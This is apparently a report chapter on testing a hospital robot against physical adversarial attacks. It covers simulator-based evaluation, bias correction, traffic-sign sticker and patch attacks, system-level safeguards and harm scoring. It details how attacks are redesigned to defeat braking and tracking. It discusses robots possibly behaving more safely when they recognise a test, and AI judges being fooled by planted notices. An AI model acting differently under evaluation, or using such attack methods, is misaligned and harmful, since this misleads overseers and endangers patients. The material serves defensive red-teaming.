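Building a detailed physics simulation of a hospital ward takes a lot of work, and liquids and soft objects such as cloth are hard to model. Video models can avoid these problems. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* retrains Google's Veo 2 video generator on robot recordings. Given the current camera images and a sequence of planned robot positions, the model generates what four cameras would see as the robot moves through those positions. Google's earlier method, RoboART, predicts success from the first image alone, whereas the video model simulates the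 whole attempt.

The researchers tested eight versions of a policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in generated video and on a real two-armed robot. The video model ranked the versions correctly but underestimated their success rates. The same happened with one policy under the four kinds of change, such as new objects and new backgrounds, where the correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. The invented table of four robots shows the same pattern.

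The researchers also used the system for red teaming. They generated scenes and instructions, then used an AI model to keep only those that contained a hazard, left something ambiguous, and required the robot to consider both the image and the instruction. An image editor added the dangerous objects to a photograph, and the policy then acted in the generated video. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand next to the block. It also closed a laptop as instructed, with a pair of scissors still on the keyboard.

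The researchers then set up these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. This is good evidence that a video model can find real hazards. Using the model is also safer, because no one had to put a hand in front of a robot to discover the first problem.

But the researchers present these cases as examples and give no success rate for the predictions. Judging the method's reliability would require knowing how many predicted hazards failed to appear on the real robot and how many real hazards the video model missed. The second number is harder to obtain because it requires physical trials of scenes that looked harmless in simulation. A team should include a random sample of those scenes in its physical trials.

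The system also has technical limits. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, which is long enough to close a laptop but not to carry a tray down a corridor. The model sometimes made mistakes when the gripper touched small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. People scored the videos by eye, so they could discard such a run, but a program that searched automatically for failures might report it as a real one.

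### Combining simulated and physical trials

A biased simulator can still help a team estimate a rate if the team measures the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) developed such a method, SureSim, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. It uses a statistical technique that astronomers can also use to count spiral galaxies. A vision model classifies a huge number of galaxies, people classify a small sample of them, and the disagreements in the sample provide a correction for the whole set.

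For a robot, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a large number of scenes at random from the deployment distribution.
2. Choose a small number of them, $n$, at random. Run each of these both physically and in simulation.
3. Run the remaining $N$ scenes in simulation only.
4. Calculate how far the physical results differ from the simulated ones in the pairs, and add that difference to the average of the simulation-only scenes.

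Written as a formula, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i}_{\text{large simulated set}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)}_{\text{correction from the pairs}}$$

where $Y_i$ is the physical result in scene $i$ and $f_i$ is the simulated result in a copy of that scene. For hazards, each is 1 if the hazard occurred and 0 if it didn't.

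Suppose the hospital team tests one notice in 50 paired scenes and 1,000 further simulated ones. The robot blocks the fire door in 100 of the 1,000 simulated scenes, or 10%. In the pairs, it blocks the door in 8 physical trials (16%) and 4 simulated ones (8%). The estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = 0.10 + (0.16 - 0.08) = 0.18$$

or 18%. It may seem odd that this is higher than both the simulated rate and the physical one. The reason is that the 50 paired scenes were slightly easier than average. The simulated robot blocked the door in 8% of them, compared with 10% of the large set, so the physical rate of 16% is probably a little low as well. Badithela and colleagues' preferred version averages over all 1,050 simulated runs, including the paired ones, which gives 17.9% here.

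The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it understates hazards by 8 points on average, the correction will on average add those 8 points back. What matters for precision is whether the simulator gets the same individual scenes right. The 50 pairs could have turned out in different ways and still produced an estimate of 18%:

| Result in the 50 pairs | Correlation between paired results | Estimate | Standard error |
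|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 simulated hazards also occurred physically | 0.68 | 18% | 4.0 points |
| None of the 4 simulated hazards occurred physically | −0.13 | 18% | 6.9 points |
| Physical trials only, simulator ignored | | 16% | 5.2 points |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. In the first row, the simulator makes the estimate more precise. In the second row, the team would have done better to ignore the simulator, because the correction adds more noise than the extra runs remove.

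The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb. Even with unlimited simulated trials, simulation helps only if the differences $Y_i - f_i$ vary less than the physical results do:

$$\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2r\sigma_Y\sigma_f < \sigma_Y^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}$$

Here $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the physical and simulated results, and $r$ is the correlation between the paired results. If the two standard deviations are equal, $r$ must exceed 0.5.

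This correlation differs from the 0.96 that Kim and colleagues reported, which compares average success across policies. SureSim needs a simulator that can predict in which scenes a single policy will succeed or fail. This is much harder, and even a simulator that ranks ten policies perfectly could be useless for SureSim.

### How many physical trials it saves

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real arm that picked up and placed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired evaluations and asked how many purely physical ones would give an equally narrow confidence interval.

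| Policy and test | Correlation in the pairs | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained from scratch on one object, tested on others | About 0.7 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

In the last case, π0's average score in simulation was 0.93, close to its 0.98 on the real arm. But π0 almost always succeeded, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. This is a problem for safety testing, because a reasonably safe robot rarely causes a hazard. SureSim may therefore help least with the robots that are closest to ready for use.

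The researchers also had advantages that a red team might not have. They gave partial credit for a grasp that didn't lead to complete success, and they averaged about 20 slightly different simulated runs for each physical starting position. For the policy trained from scratch, they also averaged the physical results over five starting positions per object. These methods smooth out chance differences between paired runs. The researchers warn that matching one pass-or-fail trial with one simulated run is unlikely to give a high correlation when the policy has some randomness. Whether the water jug falls is a pass-or-fail result, so a red team should at least average many simulated runs for each physical trial.

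If savings of 20 to 25% carried over to the hospital, the team could run 90 to 96 attacked trials per attacker instead of 120. That is worth having if a good simulation of the wards already exists, but building one could easily take longer than running the extra 24 to 30 trials. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, making a simulator look enough like reality can take months of expert work. The team can limit its risk by running the first 20 or so pairs and checking the correlation. If it is near zero, the remaining effort should go into physical trials.

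Someone outside the red team would also have to build the simulation of the four wards that the hospital held back, so that the team doesn't see those wards before it finishes designing its attacks.

### Why the correction fails for scenes found by a search

SureSim mathematically guarantees that its confidence interval will contain the true average with a chosen probability, such as 90%, however poor the simulator is and even with few trials. The guarantee requires that all the scenes come at random from the same deployment distribution, and that the paired scenes are a random selection from them. The average gap in the pairs is then a fair estimate of the average gap in the other scenes.

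An attack search breaks this condition because it chooses scenes based on their simulated results. Some of those scenes are dangerous in reality, but others look dangerous only because the simulator is wrong about them. A more intensive search is likely to find more of these simulator errors.

Suppose the team searches for the 50 worst scenes and uses them as its pairs. The robot blocks the fire door in 90% of these scenes in simulation but only 30% in physical tests, so the correction is −60 percentage points. Adding this to the 10% from the large random set gives an impossible hazard rate of −50%. The reverse mistake, applying the +8-point correction from random pairs to the searched scenes, is harder to spot. It gives 98% when the physical rate is 30%.

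Badithela and colleagues couldn't fully meet the condition themselves. They had no large collection of real objects with matching digital models, so they took most of their extra simulated objects from a separate digital library. They removed objects that were too unlike the real ones, but the two sets may still have differed. A hospital can avoid this mismatch by drawing all its scenes from the same log of trips.

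The team can still search for an attack in simulation, as long as it estimates the attack's success rate separately. Once it has fixed the wording and position of a notice, it can use SureSim to estimate how often that notice works in new, randomly drawn scenes. Only the surroundings have to be random, since the notice stays the same.

The team needs new pairs of simulated and physical trials for every attack. A simulator that slightly understates the effect of a notice may greatly overstate the effect of a patch, so a correction measured for one could make the estimate for the other worse. The control needs its own pairs too. The simulator might overstate how often the robot blocks the door when a harmless notice is in view, and the difference between attack and control would then be wrong even if the attack rate was right.

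### Whether robots might recognise a simulated test

All these comparisons assume that a policy treats a simulated scene much as it would treat a similar real one. Alt and colleagues expect this to stop being true because they predict that advanced robot models will soon learn to associate simulated environments with evaluations. This is partly why they plan to test on real robots from the start. If a model behaved more carefully whenever a scene looked simulated, the test would make it seem safer than it is.

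Alt and colleagues offer no measurements of robots to support this forecast. They base it on language models, which can sometimes tell that they are being evaluated, and it is uncertain whether the same holds for robots. Researchers can count how often a language model writes that it suspects a test, but a VLA that outputs only movements produces no such statements. It may also have learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, and it is unclear why that would teach it to behave better under evaluation. The concern is more plausible for robots in which a large language model reasons about the scene and writes a plan for a separate controller to carry out.

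A policy can also behave differently in simulation without detecting that it is in one. Simulated images have slightly wrong textures and shadows, and that alone can change a robot's movements. Peng and colleagues found fewer violations in simulation than on the real arm. The imperfect match between the scenes is a simpler explanation for this than policies detecting the simulation and acting more safely, but the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish the two.

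An experiment could help show whether a robot behaves differently in simulation because poor images confuse it or because it recognises a test. Researchers would run the same hazardous scenes at several levels of visual realism, along with harmless scenes of equal difficulty. If poor images merely confuse the robot, it should get worse at both as realism falls. If it recognises a test, it should avoid more hazards in the less realistic scenes while doing the harmless tasks as well as before. For a robot that plans in words, the researchers could also check whether its written reasoning mentions a test and whether it behaves more safely in the runs where it does.

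Physical trials wouldn't entirely remove the problem. The hospital's test room has a locked door, a dummy in the bed and a plastic jug with a sensor on it, and a capable model might learn that such rooms are for testing. The team can check for this by comparing the robot's ordinary deliveries in the test room with its deliveries on the wards. If it drives more slowly there, or stays farther from the dummy than from real patients, the attack results from the test room may also be too optimistic.

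## From a fooled model to a failure of the whole robot

Even a trial on a real ward gives only a component-level result if the team records just the model's output when a misleading notice comes into view. The rest of the robot may correct the model's error, pass it on or make it worse.

In a hypothetical test, two notices each mislead the hospital robot's model in 60 of 100 trials. One sends the robot towards a dummy patient, and the other makes it stop in front of a fire door.

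| | Robot sent towards patient | Robot stopped at fire door |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the wrong command | 60 | 60 |
| Other software corrects it | 15 | 0 |
| Safety system stops the wheels in time | 42 | 0 |
| Staff step in in time | 0 | 20 |
| **Hazardous outcome** | **3** | **40** |

The safety system prevents most of the collisions but none of the blocked doors, because all it can do is stop the wheels, which is what the attacker wants. If $F$ means that the model is fooled and $H$ means that the hazard occurs, then

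$$\Pr(H) = \Pr(F)\Pr(H \mid F) + \Pr(\text{not } F)\Pr(H \mid \text{not } F)$$

A component-level test measures only $\Pr(F)$. The last term can also be large, because the water-jug attack can work without fooling the model.

### Thirty attacks on four car models

The most direct evidence of this gap comes from traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), published at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested whether stickers could hide signs from four commercial car models from 2023 or 2024. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits, and one recognises both, which makes five pairings of car and sign. The researchers tested each pairing with stickers from three published attacks, each computed on two substitute models, for 30 combinations in all.

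They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and checked whether the dashboard displayed it. Without stickers, the cars displayed the signs every time. With stickers, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect, and the other two hid the sign in all three runs.

| Attack | Success on other research models, according to the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
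|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| **Overall** | **51.6%** | **2 of 30 (6.67%)** |

The original figures would have misled anyone choosing between the attacks. FTE, which looked the strongest, never worked, while RP2 reliably hid a stop sign from one car despite looking the weakest. Both successes were against stop signs, on the car that recognises both stop and speed limit signs. No attack on speed limit signs worked against that car.

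The 51.6% is a rate per video frame on research models, while the 6.67% is a rate per drive past a sign in cars whose models the attackers had never seen, so the two are not quite comparable. Three runs per combination are also few, since a sticker that worked 30% of the time would fail all three about a third of the time. The test covered only what the dashboard displayed, so it doesn't show whether a driver would have missed the sign too.

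### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Part of the gap comes from the cars' memory of signs they have detected. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial.

To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to succeed every time the car could detect it, because the car stores a sign after one detection until it has passed, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time hides it throughout with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A fake sign with a 10% chance of fooling the car each time fools it at least once with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

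The researchers turned this reasoning into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a false sign appear:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-g_i)^{m/n}, \qquad m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

They divide the approach into $n$ equal stretches of road. In stretch $i$, the hiding attack works in a share $f_i$ of the frames, and the fake works in a share $g_i$. The car can detect the sign over a distance $d$, travels at speed $v$, and needs time $t$ to store a sign, so $m$ is the number of moments.

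On six research models, the three attacks hid a printed stop sign in 39.1% of frames on average. Accounting for memory reduced this to an estimated 12.6%. One of the attacks also has a version that fakes a sign. With full access to the model, the hiding version worked in about three times as many frames as the faking version. But when memory was accounted for, faking had the higher estimated success rate, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding.

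But memory can't explain the whole gap, because the only car without memory resisted all six attacks it faced, and the only car that the stickers fooled has memory.

The formula also suggests that results from slow tests may not hold at higher speeds. A car covers 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 5 mph, but in less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, a sticker with a 90% chance of working in each second would hide the sign on about 10% of slow approaches and 66% of fast ones. Some stickers that failed on the car park roof might therefore work on a road.

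### When the moments are not independent

Successive camera frames show nearly the same scene in nearly the same light, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. This makes hiding easier and faking harder than the calculation that assumes independence implies. If every moment in an approach had the same outcome, the sticker with a 90% success rate would hide the sign on 90% of approaches, and the fake with a 10% success rate would succeed on only 10%.

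Real approaches probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the sticker always works in bright light but has only an 80% chance of working at each moment in dim light, and half of the approaches happen in each. The average is still 90% per moment, but the sticker now hides the sign on 55% of approaches instead of 35%. Frame-by-frame rates can't show this difference, so the tester has to count complete approaches.

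*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) later confirmed that faking can work on commercial cars. The study used generated pictures that most people did not take for real signs. Two production cars displayed a false speed limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. This supports the prediction about faking, but the study didn't repeat the hiding tests, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on newer cars.

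One success is enough only if it comes early. In the same study's driving simulations, a car stopped for the new fake stop sign in all ten runs but never stopped for three older fakes. The main reason seems to be that detectors can recognise the new sign from farther away. In a separate outdoor test, a detector recognised it from as far as 30 metres, but recognised one of the older fakes only from about 15 metres.

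### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Some of the same researchers had already shown how much timing matters. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed attacked stop signs at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often four detectors found them. They then fed those rates into a closed-loop simulation of a car with its own tracking, planning and braking, where each action changed what the car met next. In tests of the detector alone, the best attack hid the sign in 71.2% of cases, but none of the attacks caused a stop-sign violation in the simulated car at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

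The attacks worked mostly at long range, where failure to detect the sign didn't matter yet. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames, which was enough for the tracking software to keep tracking it. The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances at which the car has to start braking. For one detector, this raised component-level success from 41.0% to 62.3%, while violations rose from none to 80% of runs at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph.

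The original zero may understate the risk, because the simulation removed detections at random at each distance. Real missed detections tend to come several in a row, which would make the tracker lose the sign more often. The rest of the car doesn't always compensate for missed detections. An older attack that hides a pedestrian with a patterned T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and a redesigned version did so in 82%.

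Later experiments also found that the outcome depends on timing. In *AdROD* (2026), an undefended simulated car stopped safely at an attacked sign at lower speeds but failed to stop for the same kind of sign at higher speeds. In *RACF* (2026), a small physical car consistently failed to brake in time when the patch was present for at least 90% of the braking phase.

An attack with a perfect success rate can still cause only a modest change in harm. In one driving recording from *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch had a 100% attack success rate against four driving models, but the collision rate of the two worst-affected models rose only from 16.7% to 33.3%. A random texture also had a 100% success rate against one model but did not change its collision rate.

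### Parts of the robot that can overrule the model

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs in a simulator. The attacker knew each program's camera model but nothing about its other parts. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three. Patches meant to steer it off course changed the model's predictions, but the cars stayed in their lanes.

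Two of the programs had rules that compared the predicted path with a GPS route and corrected large deviations. When the researchers switched off these rules in one program, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. In the other, the attack failed even with the rules off, probably because the controller that converts a planned path into steering commands absorbed the error. Switching off safeguards one at a time shows which ones the robot depends on, and a hospital team can do this with dummies in its locked test room.

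The stopping patches probably succeeded because nothing in the programs overruled a stop. Many safeguards treat stopping as the safe response, so an attacker who wants the robot to stop faces fewer obstacles.

Extra sensors can help in a similar way. A laser scanner can detect a trolley that a patch hides from the camera, although Wong and colleagues note that earlier researchers designed objects to fool systems that combine the two sensors. A scanner doesn't help against a misleading notice, because only the camera can read it.

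Human supervisors can catch mistakes if they notice them and have time to act. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) cite an older study in which patches on the road made a car leave its lane before a driver could react. Supervisors may also have too many mistakes to catch, especially if they each watch several robots. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability would make 100 mistakes a day.

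An attacker who can adapt may also affect the whole system more than a test of single images would suggest. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker's car drives ahead of a self-driving car and keeps changing the patch it displays. This attack diverted the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes.

### What physical tests and developers have shown so far

Physical tests on small research cars are useful, but some of these cars have little that could overrule the model. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines onto a track in ten trials. The steering command moved by an average of 0.27 on the car's control scale, while computing load barely changed. The car used one camera, had no special defences and drove at walking pace, so the result is weak evidence of how a product with several sensors and safeguards would behave.

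Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* advises users to combine its vision-language-action (VLA) model with a separate reasoning model and with controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. A test of the VLA alone doesn't show how a robot built this way would behave. A later card for the On-Device model (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports red teaming on specific robots, with measures that include collision rates and quality of movement. To judge such tests, a hospital would also need to know what the attackers did, how many trials they ran and how often the robot failed without an attack.

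Anthropic has published a test with detailed results, but it used a simulated robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of the robot. The models nearly always answered the written questions safely. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in everyday use. Still, the written questions, a component-level test, made the models look much safer than they were when controlling the robot.

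The company Robocurve has tested real robot arms with dangerous instructions. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports that three models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The trials tested requests from a robot's user rather than changes a stranger makes to its surroundings.

As of December 2026, no robot developer appears to have published a physical test of environmental manipulation on a complete product, with an attacker profile, matched controls and success rates. Results that include human supervisors also seem to be missing.

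### From cars to arms and humanoids

In any robot, the model can make an error without the robot making one, but the percentages from driving don't apply to other robots. A car should never touch anything, so a simple safety system can brake whenever an object comes too close. The hospital robot's arm has to touch trays, cloths and sometimes hands, so its safeguards have to limit force and speed rather than forbid contact. Those limits might prevent a crushed finger, but they wouldn't stop the robot from picking up the wrong medicine.

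Stopping is also a less reliable safeguard. A stationary car is usually fairly safe, but an arm that freezes while holding hot soup over a patient is not, and a humanoid may fall over if it loses power.

Most VLAs also differ in having almost no memory, so seeing an object clearly once won't protect the robot if a patch hides the object a second later. The robot may also recover as soon as the patch is out of view. But a single error is enough when the harm is irreversible, just as a single detection is enough for a fake sign to work. If an attack has a 1% chance of making the gripper open at each of 100 independent moments, the robot will drop its load 63% of the time.

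The physical evidence on robot arms comes mostly from laboratory set-ups without a product's full safeguards or staff. There is even less physical evidence on humanoids, and the magnetic-tag attack didn't involve a learned policy.

### What has to match the robot in use

A system-level result applies to the system that the team tested. For the hospital, the following should match:

| Part of the system | What should match | Example of a change that calls for a new test |
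|---|---|---|
| Software | Model version, standing instructions, memory and tracking settings | The manufacturer retrains the model |
| Sensors | Cameras, touch sensors and their positions | A technician mounts the camera lower |
| Movement | Driving speed, braking and grip force | The robot brakes more gently to avoid spills |
| Safeguards | Stopping distance, force limits and emergency stop | The hospital shortens the stopping distance for narrow corridors |
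| Staffing | Robots per supervisor, alerts and response times, day and night | One supervisor takes over a second ward |
| Use | Loads, routes and ward layout | The robot starts carrying hot drinks |

Changing another part of the robot can affect whether an attack causes a failure, even if the model stays the same. In one comparison in the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, the same stop-sign attack caused violations in 50% of simulated runs when the car braked gently and in none when it braked hard. If a hospital softened its robot's braking to keep soup from spilling, an earlier good test result might no longer hold.

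Repeating every trial after every update would be impractical. For a small change, the team can rerun its most successful attacks and their controls, focusing on hazards the change could affect. When the model changes, the team also has to search for new attacks, because an adversarial patch made for the old model may fail on the new one only because it transfers poorly.

The hospital should ask the manufacturer to keep the software version fixed during testing and to announce later updates. For each of the 120 attacked trials and their controls, the team should log the version, the model's command, any correction by other software, any safety stop, any action by staff, and what the robot did. If the robot stops at the fire door, the team can then tell from the log whether the notice misled the model or the safety system reacted to a trolley.

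The night trials should use the normal night staff. If one person supervises twelve robots at 3 a.m., a test with an engineer watching a single robot will overestimate how quickly someone would clear the door. The team should let the robot block a door that is out of use, with a lookout nearby, and time how long the supervisor takes to move the robot. If the hospital later gives that supervisor eight more robots, the team should repeat this part of the test even if the software hasn't changed.

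## Scoring outcomes and stating the risk

In one night trial, the robot might block the fire door for two minutes until the supervisor moves it. In another, its arm might strike the dummy patient in the face. An attack success rate can count each of these as one success, so a reader who sees only the rate can't tell which happened.

### What one success rate hides

The success rate in *Hidden in Plain Sight* counts failed tasks, so an arm that freezes in mid-air scores the same as one that hits somebody. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which attacks robots by rewording their instructions, counts an attack as successful only if the robot reaches the attacker's target and also fails its assigned task. Under that rule, an attack that made a robot scald a patient would not count if the robot then delivered the tray. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*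 (2026), a survey, defines the rate as the share of attacks that cause "unsafe or incorrect behavior", but a hospital needs to count unsafe and incorrect behavior separately.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (*ANNIE*, 2025) argue that a stalled robot or a failed task need not be a safety violation. They call a violation critical if the robot brings a dangerous tool such as a knife too close to a person, dangerous if it moves an object too fast near someone or lets go of it too early, and risky if it collides with an object when nobody is close by. Their attacks succeeded in 52% of critical, 67% of dangerous and 50% of risky cases, but they warn against comparing these rates because the harm differs between levels. The attacks altered the camera images digitally, so the percentages don't apply to signs or stickers. The levels also describe which rule the robot broke, not how badly it hurt anyone,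 so a knife that comes a centimetre too close is a critical violation even if it touches nobody.

### Scoring safety separately from success

For ManiGuard, their simulated benchmark of 200 household tasks, Peng and colleagues wrote safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. The rule for carrying a jar is

$$(\text{on table}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{closed}) \wedge \mathbf{G}(\text{upright} \wedge \neg\text{dropped})$$

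The jar must stay on the table until ($\mathbf{W}$) its lid is closed, and it must always ($\mathbf{G}$) stay upright and off the floor. A program checks these rules against measurable quantities at every step of the simulation. For example, a jar no longer counts as upright when it tilts more than 30 degrees. The program only records violations and lets the run continue, so a robot can break a rule and still finish the task.

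Each run therefore has one of four outcomes. For π0.5, the results in the benchmark's original scenes were as follows, before and after the researchers trained it further on safe demonstrations:

| Outcome | Before, of 600 runs | After, of 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no rule broken | 2 | 179 |
| Task completed, rule broken | 9 | 12 |
| Task not completed, no rule broken | 464 | 316 |
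| Task not completed, rule broken | 125 | 93 |

Before the extra training, the robot kept to the rules in 78% of runs, which sounds fairly safe, but it completed only 11 tasks. In most runs it never touched anything relevant to the task. Peng and colleagues call a run "engaged" once any part of the arm touches such an object, and split the violation rate into two factors:

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \Pr(\text{engaged}) \times \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged})$$

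Before the extra training, the robot engaged in 41% of runs and committed a violation in 54% of those, for an overall violation rate of about 22%. Afterwards, it engaged in 84% of runs and committed a violation in 21% of those, or about 18% overall. The risk in engaged runs fell by more than half, but the overall rate fell only slightly because the robot engaged about twice as often. With π0, the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8% even though the risk in engaged runs fell. A hospital therefore needs to know both how often the robot engages and how often it commits a violation when it does.

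A robot can complete a task and still act unsafely. For each of the four trained policies, between 6 and 21% of successful runs broke a rule. Those shares include the tableware tasks, in which no simulated run broke a rule. Without those tasks, the shares are 20% for π0.5 (12 of 59 successes), 52% for π0 (30 of 58) and 76% for GR00T N1.6 (25 of 33).

The hospital team could use the same four outcomes, with some changes. ManiGuard doesn't count violations that happen before the arm first touches a relevant object, but the hospital robot could run into a visitor on its way to the table. The team should count violations from the moment the robot starts moving. It should also record separately when the robot stops and asks for help. A robot that noticed the jug on the cloth and called a nurse would have done the right thing, yet ManiGuard would put it in the same category as one that froze.

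The rate among engaged runs can be misleading when the team compares an attack with its control. If a notice makes the robot abandon most of its difficult trips, the remaining trips are easier, so the robot may look safer. The main comparison should therefore include every trial, and the two factors can then help explain the result.

### A severity scale for the hospital robot

Industrial safety standards offer a starting point for measuring harm from contact. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, published by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), limits on impact, pinching and pressure correspond either to the point where pressure becomes painful or to the onset of minor injury, such as swelling. These limits entered ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. The safety consultancy IBF Solutions notes that the newer ISO 10218-2:2025 also contains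 force and pressure limits. That standard treats clamping a hand differently from pushing an arm that can move away.

In *New standards for industrial robots*, Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) describe a simpler threshold in the companion standard, ISO 10218-1. A robot belongs to the lower-risk class only if its arm weighs at most 10 kg, moves at no more than 250 mm per second and exerts no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. They report that 50 newtons is below the onset of pain for every body area in the study the threshold is based on. Most mobile robots fall outside this class because the weight of the base also counts.

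These figures are a reference point, but they don't prove that a hospital robot is safe. ISO (2025) excludes medical uses and the healthcare of a person from ISO 10218-2, and ISO also excludes places open to the public. The limits are also less cautious than they may sound. Zimmermann (2024), in *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, sets the load limit at the 75th percentile of the pain threshold, so three quarters of the people measured would feel pain at that load. Pain doesn't necessarily mean injury, though. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, volunteers felt pain below the ISO/TS 15066 limits but could bear loads above them, and very few had even minor bruising, although a frail patient might fare much worse.

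The hospital could use this scale:

| Level | Harm | Examples | How the team decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The robot finishes safely, or stops and asks for help | Log and video |
| 1 | Disruption | A late meal, spilt cold water, blunt contact below 50 newtons | Log, video and force sensors |
| 2 | Pain or minor injury | Blunt contact at 50 newtons or more, a small bruise | Force and pressure sensors, then clinicians |
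| 3 | Serious but treatable injury | A bad scald, a broken wrist | Clinicians |
| 4 | Permanent injury or death | A fatal fall, a fatal dose of the wrong medicine | Clinicians |

Clinicians have to be able to raise the level, because force is a poor measure of the danger of a needle or hot soup. ISO (2023) has published methods for measuring forces and pressures in contact between people and robots. COVR's *Test Mobile Platform for Collision with Fixed Object (Crush)* (2020) uses an instrument that imitates the human body to measure what happens when a mobile robot traps someone against an obstacle. The protocol covers factories and warehouses, but the hospital could adapt it.

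A blocked fire door doesn't fit on the scale because it harms nobody on most nights but could kill several people in a fire. The team should report it as a separate hazard, along with how long the door was blocked, and let the hospital's fire officer judge its importance.

The team should also report how many trials reached each level, not the average level. An attack that delayed a meal in every trial would average level 1, and so would an attack that killed someone in one trial out of four and did nothing in the other three.

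### Rule monitors, human observers and AI judges

A rule monitor applies the same definition every time and records exactly when a violation happened. But it can detect only violations that someone has written a rule for, and it needs measurements. ManiGuard's program reads the position of every object from the simulator, but on a ward, tilt sensors, force sensors and the robot's log can supply only part of that information.

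Human observers can notice hazards that no rule covers, such as a patient's drip line catching on the robot's arm. They also get tired and disagree about borderline cases. At least two people should score each video independently, and the team should report how often they disagreed.

AI judges can score thousands of videos, but small error rates matter when hazards are rare. Suppose 2% of runs contain a hazard, and the judge detects 90% of those hazards but also flags 5% of the harmless runs. It will flag

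$$0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 6.7\%$$

of runs, more than three times the true rate. People should therefore check every flagged run, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many hazards the judge missed.

A misleading notice might also fool an AI judge. If a sign in the video says the area is closed for maintenance, the judge may accept it as a good reason for the robot to stop in front of the fire door. Cropping out the notice, as with human scorers, reduces this risk.

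For the hospital, outcomes that sensors can measure should be scored from sensor data, and people should score the rest. An AI judge is most useful for finding the parts of long recordings that people should watch.

### Cost, timing, detection and recovery

Attacks with the same success rate can require very different amounts of time and resources. In a test of the query-only attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the success rate rose from 49% with about 12,800 queries per patch to 100% with about 205,000. The patch made with fewer queries may have done little more than a harmless picture would. For every attack, the team should report preparation time, computing resources, queries, time on site and the number of visits.

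The time from the start of the attack to the failure shows whether anyone could have intervened. Peng and colleagues measured it from first contact and found that the weakest policies usually broke a rule almost immediately. Measuring from the start of the run would have been misleading, because one policy took so long to touch anything in the drawer tasks that its violations appeared to come 40% of the way through. For the hospital robot, the clock should start when the manipulation first comes into the camera's view.

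Detection matters most against an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding and, independently, a chance $d$ that staff catch the attacker, the chance of at least one success before the attacker has to stop is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}$$

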